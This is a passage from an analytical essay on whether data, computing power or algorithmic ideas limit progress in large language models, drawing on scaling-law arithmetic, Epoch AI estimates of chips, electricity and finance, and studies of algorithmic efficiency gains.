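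In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applies similar arithmetic to every input. He uses the formulas that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020 and defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the amount of data as the 11th, so returns diminish least steeply for data. Doubling accuracy takes about a million times the compute, 8,000 times the parameters or 2,000 times the data, if the other inputs are plentiful.

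Ord's multiples are much larger than those in the table because Kaplan's formulas, which have no floor for the unpredictability of language, describe halving the whole loss. The exact powers also deserve caution because they come from the study whose advice on dividing compute between model and data did not hold up. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later work traced much of that failure to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and compute and tuned models of different sizes.

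The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who leads work on Google's Gemini models, has said that each improvement now takes exponentially more effort. He was talking about making models bigger, so his remark isn't evidence that data is scarce. Diminishing returns explain why gains get more expensive, and even a developer with unlimited free text would have to pay about 49 times as much to halve the combined penalty.

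### How much ability a small fall in loss brings

The arithmetic so far concerns loss, but buyers care about what a model can do. If small reductions in loss bring large gains in capability, returns that look poor when measured by loss may still be good when measured by capability.

Chinchilla and Gopher can be compared directly because they used about the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' figures imply that Chinchilla's loss on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was about 4% lower than Gopher's (1.97 against 2.05). Its share of wrong answers on the 57-subject exam was 19% lower. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Hoffmann's team warn that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which may have included more of the test articles. If so, the true difference in loss was even smaller.

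GPT-4.5 is a more ambiguous case. OpenAI aimed for a tenfold jump in scale, and on the refit, ten times the compute cuts the combined penalty by about a third. In the discussion that Lockwood quotes, the company's researchers said the small fall in loss gave the model more common sense and a better grasp of nuance and context. They tracked loss on OpenAI's private code, because a model trained on most of the internet may already have seen any public test. Lockwood found the model "not very interesting" and thought its quality did not justify its price, which was 15 times that of GPT-4o for input and ten times for output. Both judgements could be right, because customers may not pay for an improvement that is clear to researchers.

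Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a reason why small improvements could matter a great deal. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole. The model then completes t steps with probability p^t, and the longest task it can finish with probability s has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

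steps. For a success rate of one half, 98% accuracy per step allows 34 steps, 99% allows 69 and 99.5% allows 138. A test of single steps would show gains of one point and then half a point, while the length of the longest task doubled each time.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, so Sinha's team tested the idea. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones kept the total correct for markedly more turns. Even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy dropped as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. This happened to larger models too, but not to models trained to reason before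 answering. In a version with many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model based on it, managed over 100, an improvement that did not require a new stock of web text.

Compounding alone does not cancel diminishing returns. Suppose the error rate per step fell in proportion to the combined penalty. Halving the error rate would then double the length of task a model could complete, but it would take 49 times the compute, or almost three years if compute grew fourfold a year. Yet Sinha and colleagues cite measurements by METR, a group that tests AI models, in which the length of software tasks that leading models could complete doubled every seven months. Either errors fall much faster than the penalty does, or most of the progress came from something other than larger pretraining runs.

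A model's earnings need not follow its loss either. Ord points out that financial returns may rise steeply with quality, so a developer could keep paying exponentially higher bills and still profit. DePue similarly argues that a dataset that improves a model by 1% could justify a very high price if it lets a system that does 99% of a job do all of it. On this reasoning, the hundredfold bill can be worth paying, provided there is enough text to train on.

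### What has to be true for data to be the limit

More expensive gains point to a limit set by data only if the stock of text hardly grows and every substitute for it is poor. If both hold, the data penalty stops falling however much a developer spends. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), extra compute allows only repeated passes over the same tokens when text is the constraint, while compute is the constraint when text is plentiful.

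The point at which a developer reaches that boundary depends on how many tokens it uses per parameter. If DePue's 300 trillion tokens are all usable, a run at 20 tokens per parameter would exhaust them at 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or about $43 billion at the prices used above. Overtraining at Olmo 3's ratio of 170 would exhaust them at about $5 billion. Both figures are far above the cost of any documented run. But the cost of reaching the boundary rises with the square of the amount of usable text. If only a third of that text were good enough, the overtrained run would reach the boundary at about $560 million, less than the $800 million that the same method gives for Grok 4. However, xAI may have used much of Grok 4's compute for reinforcement learning, which does not use up web text in the same way.

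Developers can try to make up for scarce text by licensing private archives, repeating the text they have, generating new text or training on images and video. According to Nature, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. The argument for a data limit fails if any of these methods works well enough at scale, which does not depend on the exponents.

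DePue's point about unrecorded knowledge is harder to answer, and it does not depend on the exponents. The Chinchilla law counts tokens regardless of subject, but a dataset of any size may contain nothing about how a hospital schedules its operating theatres. Adding more web text would not fix that, and neither would training on the same text again. His evidence is that models do best where developers have collected the most data, mainly in programming. But programming also has the advantage that a computer can check whether code runs, while it can seldom check whether legal advice is sound. Models might still be worse at law even if developers collected as many documents about it as about software.

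## The case that computing power is the limit

Developers who run short of text can train on the same text again or build a larger model, but they can't start a training run without enough chips. Researchers who see computing power as the limit think AI advances only as fast as chipmakers, power companies and lenders can provide new data centres. Their best evidence is that developers have had to choose between bigger training runs and other uses of their chips.

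### How many chips one run ties up

OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-5, which it released in summer 2025. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. OpenAI instead used less than it had for GPT-4.5. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, examined the reasons that year with help from Josh You of Epoch AI.

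You estimated that a 10^27 run takes at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. The formula used earlier gives a similar answer, about 800 million chip-hours, or five and a half months on 200,000 H100s. He also calculated what repeating GPT-4's pretraining at a hundred times the scale would take. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, so the larger run would need 2.5 million A100s for the same period. An H100 does about three times as much work, so roughly 800,000 of them would be enough. That is four times the first estimate because the run is about twice as large and has to finish in little more than half the time.

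OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. Even the smaller run would have occupied about half of them for three months, which You said "would be pretty irresponsible". Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute is used to answer users' requests, which would leave about 280,000 chips for all training and experiments.

Training is also most efficient when all the chips are at a single site, because chips working on the same run constantly exchange results. Transformer reported that only one site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, was thought to be large enough. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) put Colossus at 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts in March 2025.

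This shortage did not last. OpenAI ended 2025 with computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so a run on 200,000 H100s would have taken only 11% of it. Epoch AI expected xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. A site that size could do the 10^27 run in about a month. Even so, You did not expect anyone to pretrain a model at that scale before 2027.

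Transformer gives a second reason for the pause. Developers had found that reinforcement learning improved their models for a small fraction of the cost of a larger pretraining run, and GPT-4.5 had disappointed many users. So chips were scarce partly because OpenAI had better uses for them. Transformer expected pretraining to become attractive again as reinforcement learning runs grew and lost their cost advantage.

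### Why the leading companies can outgrow the chip supply for only a few years

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the long-run growth in training compute at four to five times a year, though there is little data on closed models after early 2025. New chip capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023, according to Epoch AI. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. AI companies' spending on compute has also grown faster than the chip supply, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

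| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times | Trend to early 2025 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | About 4 times | 2024 and 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | 2023 to 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times | Recent years |
| Computing power of the largest single site | 3.3 times | Since August 2024 |
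| Computing power of all AI chips in the world | About 3 times | 2025 |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | About 2.5 times | Since 2024 |

Computing power normally grows faster than spending because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. A company that triples its budget in a year therefore normally gets nearly four times the compute. In the first months of 2026, anyone renting chips by the hour lost this advantage because rental prices rose by about 30%.

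A company can grow faster than the total supply by taking chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest went to other developers, to systems that recommend videos and advertisements, and to many smaller users. The two companies' share changes as follows:

share after t years = starting share × (company growth ÷ world growth)^t

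In Epoch AI's example, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world's supply grows only 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales suggest, they would use every AI chip in the world in under three and a half years. They would have to slow down well before that, since Google and Meta also want chips for their own models.

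After that, the leading companies could increase their computing power only as fast as the industry builds more. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year, which it thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, so progress would slow but not stop.

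### Competition between training and customers

Serving customers uses a growing share of the available computing power. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Companies earn money immediately from chips that answer requests, but they earn nothing from chips used for training until the model is released, and may earn nothing even then.

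Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares how many tokens the world's chips can produce with how many people want. Capacity for a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold, judging by the tokens that Google and other providers processed. The comparison is rough because many of those tokens came from small, cheap models. The world still had enough capacity for short requests, but programming agents are harder to serve because they read very long inputs before they write anything. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for such work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, faster than its earlier estimate but still slower than demand.

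The shortage affected Anthropic in spring 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, and that the company scheduled training around peak hours. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that a customer who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Limits are therefore hard to avoid on a flat monthly subscription. According to Tae Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI has told investors that its larger supply of compute is an advantage over Anthropic.

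The shortage came partly from caution, though, because Anthropic had not bought every chip it could. Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, because a company has to commit to chips before it knows how many customers it will have. If demand fell short, the bill could bankrupt the company.

Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which is good evidence that it was short of compute. But xAI chose to rent out a site equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, enough for a very large training run, instead of using it. Something other than the number of chips must have limited xAI, whether money, customers or ideas about what to train. The Information's report of unsold servers and falling rental rates, mentioned earlier, also suggests that the shortage is uneven and can ease quickly.

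### Chips and memory

The most detailed study of the physical limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from August 2024. It identifies two bottlenecks in chip production: high-bandwidth memory, which has to feed data to the processor very quickly, and packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. Making the processors themselves was not the immediate obstacle, since the two million H100s expected in 2024 would have used only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and memory makers had sold nearly all their output until then.

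Memory has since grown from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The supply of computing power can still jump when a new product arrives. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, with only about 65% more chips.

Larger expansions of computing power take longer. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and building a data centre takes one to two years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Re-equipping a chip factory takes about two years, and building an advanced one takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the wait. Investors will want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, so longer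 waits mean slower growth. By this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster expected around 2030 if the trend continued would arrive in about 2035 instead.

OpenAI shows no sign of this slowdown yet. The prediction assumed that its compute was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year in dollar terms, and its spending has since grown faster. Epoch AI acknowledged that training runs could escape the slowdown for a year or two if companies gave them a larger share of their chips.

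### Electricity

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run in 2030 by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. If growth in training computation continued at the same rate, a run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

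Later estimates are similar or higher. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimate that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that they project a single machine in June 2030 with 2 million chips, costing $200 billion and drawing 9 gigawatts.

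Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. By the 2024 study's estimate, paying for its own gas power plants would add about 20% to a developer's hardware costs, rising to 40% by 2030. But spending more does not bring power online much faster. A gas or solar plant takes under two years to build, but a new transmission line typically takes about ten, and new power plants in the United States have waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

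### The time a run may take

Developers can also get more computation from the same chips by training for longer. Frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

But a very long run has a hidden cost. *The longest training run*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the reason: a competitor can start later, with better chips and better methods, and still overtake it. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run lasting T years must start T years before that date. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, and the run is stuck with those available when it began, its value is proportional to

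T × g^(−T)

A longer run increases the first factor and reduces the second. Their product is largest when T = 1/ln(g). Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chip performance for the same money improves 1.35-fold, which makes g about 4.05 and the best length 8.6 months. Uncertainty in those rates widens the estimate to 6 to 14 months. On the current trend, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, but could do so as early as August 2025 or as late as September 2029.

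If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3 to 3.5 a year, down from 4 to 5. Developers might make up the difference with more chips. A LessWrong commenter also asks why a company would not move a half-trained model to newer hardware. Epoch AI accepts that developers can add chips during a run, which makes the limit less strict than the formula suggests.

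### Money

Anthropic is a good test of whether finance holds back expansion, because it arranged large projects while it was still fairly small. In November 2025, it announced a $50 billion investment in American data centres, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan.

Most of it, $34.5 billion, pays for over a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Investors lend the money to a company set up for the purpose, which buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. Another $15.2 billion pays for building five data centres, and Google guarantees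 part of the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The evidence is strong for Anthropic in 2026, but these loans depend on Broadcom and Google, which profit from selling the equipment and have other obligations. The large cloud companies also have less financial room than they did. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

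The Information instead calls capital the main bottleneck, drawing on a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies depend on raising money to buy chips, so they run into this limit sooner than Google would. The article cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, well above Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion.

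### A forecast for 2030, and how it stands now

The 2024 study combined these limits to forecast the largest training run that would be feasible by 2030. The answer was about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly ten thousand times the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI did not predict that anybody would pay for such a run, which would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. The ranges for each limit were wide:

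| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI thought electricity would limit training first and chips second. It called data the most uncertain limit. The limit in the last row exists because a model must finish learning from one batch of text before starting the next, so even unlimited chips could not make a run arbitrarily fast. Epoch AI considered that limit distant.

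The supply of chips and electricity has grown quickly since then. The study's central estimate was that the best-supplied American company could gather about 8 gigawatts for one run by 2030. Forecasters that Epoch AI cites expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI expects to pass 10 in 2027, though these totals include power for serving customers. The forecast run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so if one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach about 100 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and at recent growth rates the total would pass 100 million during 2027.

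No single site will be large enough by then. The biggest planned site in Epoch AI's data, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. A training run using 20 million H100-equivalents would have to span at least five sites of that size. The study found that distance alone would not prevent this. Even data centres connected by an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre could exchange updates every 110 milliseconds, or about 240 million times in 300 days, far more often than the forecast run would need. The connections would also have to carry much more data than one of today's switches can handle, but Epoch AI expected companies to be able to build them.

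Training runs are harder to judge. Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was ahead of the study's trend in July 2025. The same trend would put the largest run at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, and nobody has documented one that size. Starting from Grok 4, training compute would have to roughly triple each year to reach the forecast by the end of 2030. If no larger run has taken place since, it would now have to grow about 4.5 times a year.

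In its 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still expected growth to continue to the end of the decade. The most credible reasons it gave for a change of pace, which did not include data, were investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI automating much of its own research.

By the study's own figures, however, data matters more than its ranking suggests. The lowest estimate for data would limit runs to 6 × 10^28, well short of the forecast, and it assumes 20 tokens per parameter. At Olmo 3's ratio of about 170, the same text would run out at 7 × 10^27, below the lowest estimate for any other limit in the table. The estimate also counts images and video as substitutes for text, so the limit would be lower still if models learn less from them than Epoch AI assumed.

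Computing power and data may run short together. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay also posted on LessWrong, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 and that natural text will run out at around the same time. If so, it would be hard to tell from the slowdown alone which shortage caused it.

### Rising scores and the reply from the data side

Progress has not stalled so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one scale, and its highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, so the gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. The index had switched to a new statistical method that month, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so comparisons with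 the earlier trend are approximate.

These scores are evidence against the view that a shortage of data has already halted progress, but they do not show that extra compute produced the gains. Developers typically change compute, data and training methods together between one record-setting model and the next, and they publish little about any of them. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less pretraining compute. A similar rise in the index could come from a larger training run, a better collection of programming tasks or a more efficient way of learning from the same text.

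People who think data is the limit can also accept nearly everything in the case for compute and still disagree with the conclusion. Chips are easier to buy than good new text, so a company would put most of its budget into chips even if text were the scarcer input. A shortage of text would lead it to buy even more chips because, as the earlier example showed, each improvement takes more compute without fresh text. Much of the demand for chips also comes from customers using the models, which is little evidence of what would improve them.

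Many developers overtrain their models, meaning they use more text than the compute-optimal amount for the model's size. That would be an odd choice if they lacked text, which supports the case that computing power is the limit. The argument is fairly convincing for a model like Olmo 3, whose training text was a small part of what the web offers. It is less convincing for the largest runs, which need far more text. If text were becoming the scarcer input for those runs, developers would be training on fewer tokens per parameter as their budgets grew, but most of them keep their token and parameter counts secret.

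## The case that algorithms and research ideas are the limit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites GPT-5's improvement on GPT-4.5 as an example of rising efficiency, meaning the same performance for less compute. Some researchers think most progress comes from such efficiency gains. In their view, results depend mainly on how well a developer uses its training budget, and good new methods are scarcer than chips or text.

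### Sutskever's return to research

Ilya Sutskever, who had warned in 2024 that there is only one internet, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He said researchers tried many different things from 2012 to 2020, then mostly scaled up pretraining until 2025. In his view, companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, since more data and compute reliably gave a better model, while new ideas can't be produced on demand. He thought this period was ending because pretraining will run out of data and because he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

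He also thought there were now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". In the 1990s, researchers had good ideas, but their computers were too small to prove them. He argued that today's computers are large enough. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two chips. A 2017 paper introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. None of its experiments used more than 64 chips, which he equated to about two of today's.

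Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. He also accepted that building the best system takes much more compute, especially when every company follows the same approach. His own company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that larger companies divide their research compute among many projects. His company stands to benefit if ideas matter more than chips, though he may also have founded it because he believed they do.

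Sutskever thinks the missing idea concerns generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. Models need far more examples than people do, and a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain this advantage for sight and movement, but it can hardly explain why people learn mathematics and programming so well, since both are too recent. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning. He declined to describe his ideas for reproducing it, so outsiders cannot test them. According to The Decoder, he later clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, so rising benchmark scores do not refute his view.

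### Why better methods don't lower the bill

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, quotes at length from Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay, which explains why more efficient training doesn't necessarily reduce spending. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given score. A developer can then score 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. But a company competing to have the best model gains little from reaching 60% for less money, so it still spends the $100 million and gets a better model.

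Researchers combine the two sources of improvement in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = compute × efficiency gain

If methods improve threefold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $33 million next year and under $4 million in three years. The compute used in frontier training runs has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Combined with the threefold improvement in methods, that would increase effective compute fifteenfold a year.

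Under the refitted Chinchilla law, halving the combined penalty takes about 49 times the compute. Better methods alone would achieve the same reduction in about 3.5 years if they improved efficiency threefold a year. More compute alone would take 2.4 years if it grew fivefold a year, and both together would take 1.4 years. A developer that held its compute constant would take about two years longer than its rivals to achieve each halving, because they would learn most of the same methods and also buy more chips.

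In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about $43,000. A small open-source program called nanochat now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, with the cost halving about every nine months. But the record cost of a training run rose from about $2 million for GPT-3 to $500 million for Grok 4.

### How fast methods have improved

The figure that people quote most often comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, along with their loss on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which a later publication date works like having more data and a larger model. For data, the adjustment is

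D_eff = D × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

The analysis treats a newer model as equivalent to one from a reference year trained on more tokens. It estimates how fast this effective amount of data grows each year, and does the same for parameters. The results imply that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the estimates imply that better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute.

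Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years. Ho and colleagues estimated each factor's contribution by averaging how much it improved predictions over every order in which the factors could be added. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%, so scale contributed most of the progress even in the study behind the 22,000-fold figure.

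The team never saw a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, in their data. Their statistical model also assumes that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, the first author, called this "clearly false" in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

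Other researchers measure algorithmic progress by test scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and estimates how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each score with the least compute so far, then averages the trends using subjective weights. Both methods depend on small numbers of models, which can distort the estimates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, each year.

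| Estimate | What stays fixed | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with later data | Loss on standard texts | 3 times (1.5 to 64) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined test score | 6 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Combined test score | About 60 times |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Performance in general | 2 to 6 times |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | Capability, including later training | About 10 times (2 to 50) |

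*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites another estimate of "three times a year" for the fall in the price of reaching a fixed score with models that anyone can download, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. That is mainly the price of using a model rather than training one. It falls partly because of distillation, the training of small models on the output of large ones, which does not make the large ones cheaper to train.

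### Many small improvements and two large ones

If methods improve severalfold every year, we should be able to list the improvements and add them up. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They swapped components of a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters between older and newer versions, one at a time, and measured the compute needed to reach the same loss.

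| Component | Compute saved by the newer version |
|---|---|
| Where and how the model rescales its internal values | 1.87 times |
| The rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 times |
| How the model marks each token's position | 1.44 times |
| The function inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| The schedule for shrinking the adjustments | Under 1.05 times |

The savings shrank further when the team reversed four of these changes together. The newer Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the older one, whereas multiplying the separate results would have given 3.55. A component may work badly in a design built around its replacement, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what that part contributes.

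Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the main earlier design, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Together, that change and all the others made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for three things they did not test (better data, better tokenizers, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token) brought the total to about 76 times, but 22,000 is still nearly 300 times as large.

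They found most of the missing gain by varying the compute. For each design, the loss above the irreducible minimum falls as compute C to the power −α. They measured an α of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute shows that the Transformer's advantage grows as

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

so ten times the compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger. The older and newer Transformers, by contrast, had almost the same exponent. The smaller changes saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every size the team tested.

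The switch from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute to the Chinchilla rule is the other change whose value depends on scale. The two methods give similar results in the range Kaplan's team tested but diverge in larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their level for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a gain of 352 times to the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7 times to the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 times to everything else. The combined gain is about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. The first two changes, which depend on scale, supply 88% of the total when the gains are compared by their logarithms, which the team use because the gains multiply. Better data, untested innovations or an error in the exponents might account for the remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000.

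The exponents are the weakest part of the estimate. The experiments took three days on eight older chips, with models of at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout that range, so the concentration of the gain in a few ideas is more credible than its total size.

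The study may even understate the importance of scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points to research on mixture-of-experts models, a design that Gundlach and colleagues count as a twofold saving at any scale. In two other studies, the saving grows with compute. One puts it at sevenfold for runs of 10^22 FLOP, and the other at 20-fold for runs of 10^20 FLOP. Either result would add a third large idea to the list.

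### Why compute and ideas cannot split the credit

If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then found nothing else, its advantage over the LSTM would still have grown with their budgets, and a study like that of Ho and colleagues would have recorded years of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but that its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a constant factor of two.

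Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from methods at 10^16 FLOP was perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would give over ten years. Forethought used an earlier version of their figures to estimate that if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and almost all of that smaller gain would still have come from the Transformer.

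Someone who favours ideas can reply that without the Transformer, all those chips would have been training LSTMs at a small fraction of the efficiency. Both arguments are correct. When an idea becomes more valuable with more compute, part of the gain requires both, so any percentage split depends on which one the comparison removes first. A question with a clearer answer is whether the next improvement would cost less through more chips or more research.

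The findings of Gundlach and colleagues give some support to Sutskever's view. If two ideas supplied most of a decade's gain, small, steady improvements are no substitute for another idea as important as the Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar conclusion from a reading of the literature. Its author, who has no experience of training language models, estimates that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 have produced a tenfold gain beyond the Transformer, or roughly 30% a year.

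That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, and Amodei knows far more about what companies do in private. The essay suggests that he counts some gains twice. When a company buys more chips, its utilisation might fall from 60% to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, each chip becomes 1.5 times as productive. But anyone who counted the additional chips at 60% utilisation has already included that gain. Amodei may also be including better data or unpublished methods.

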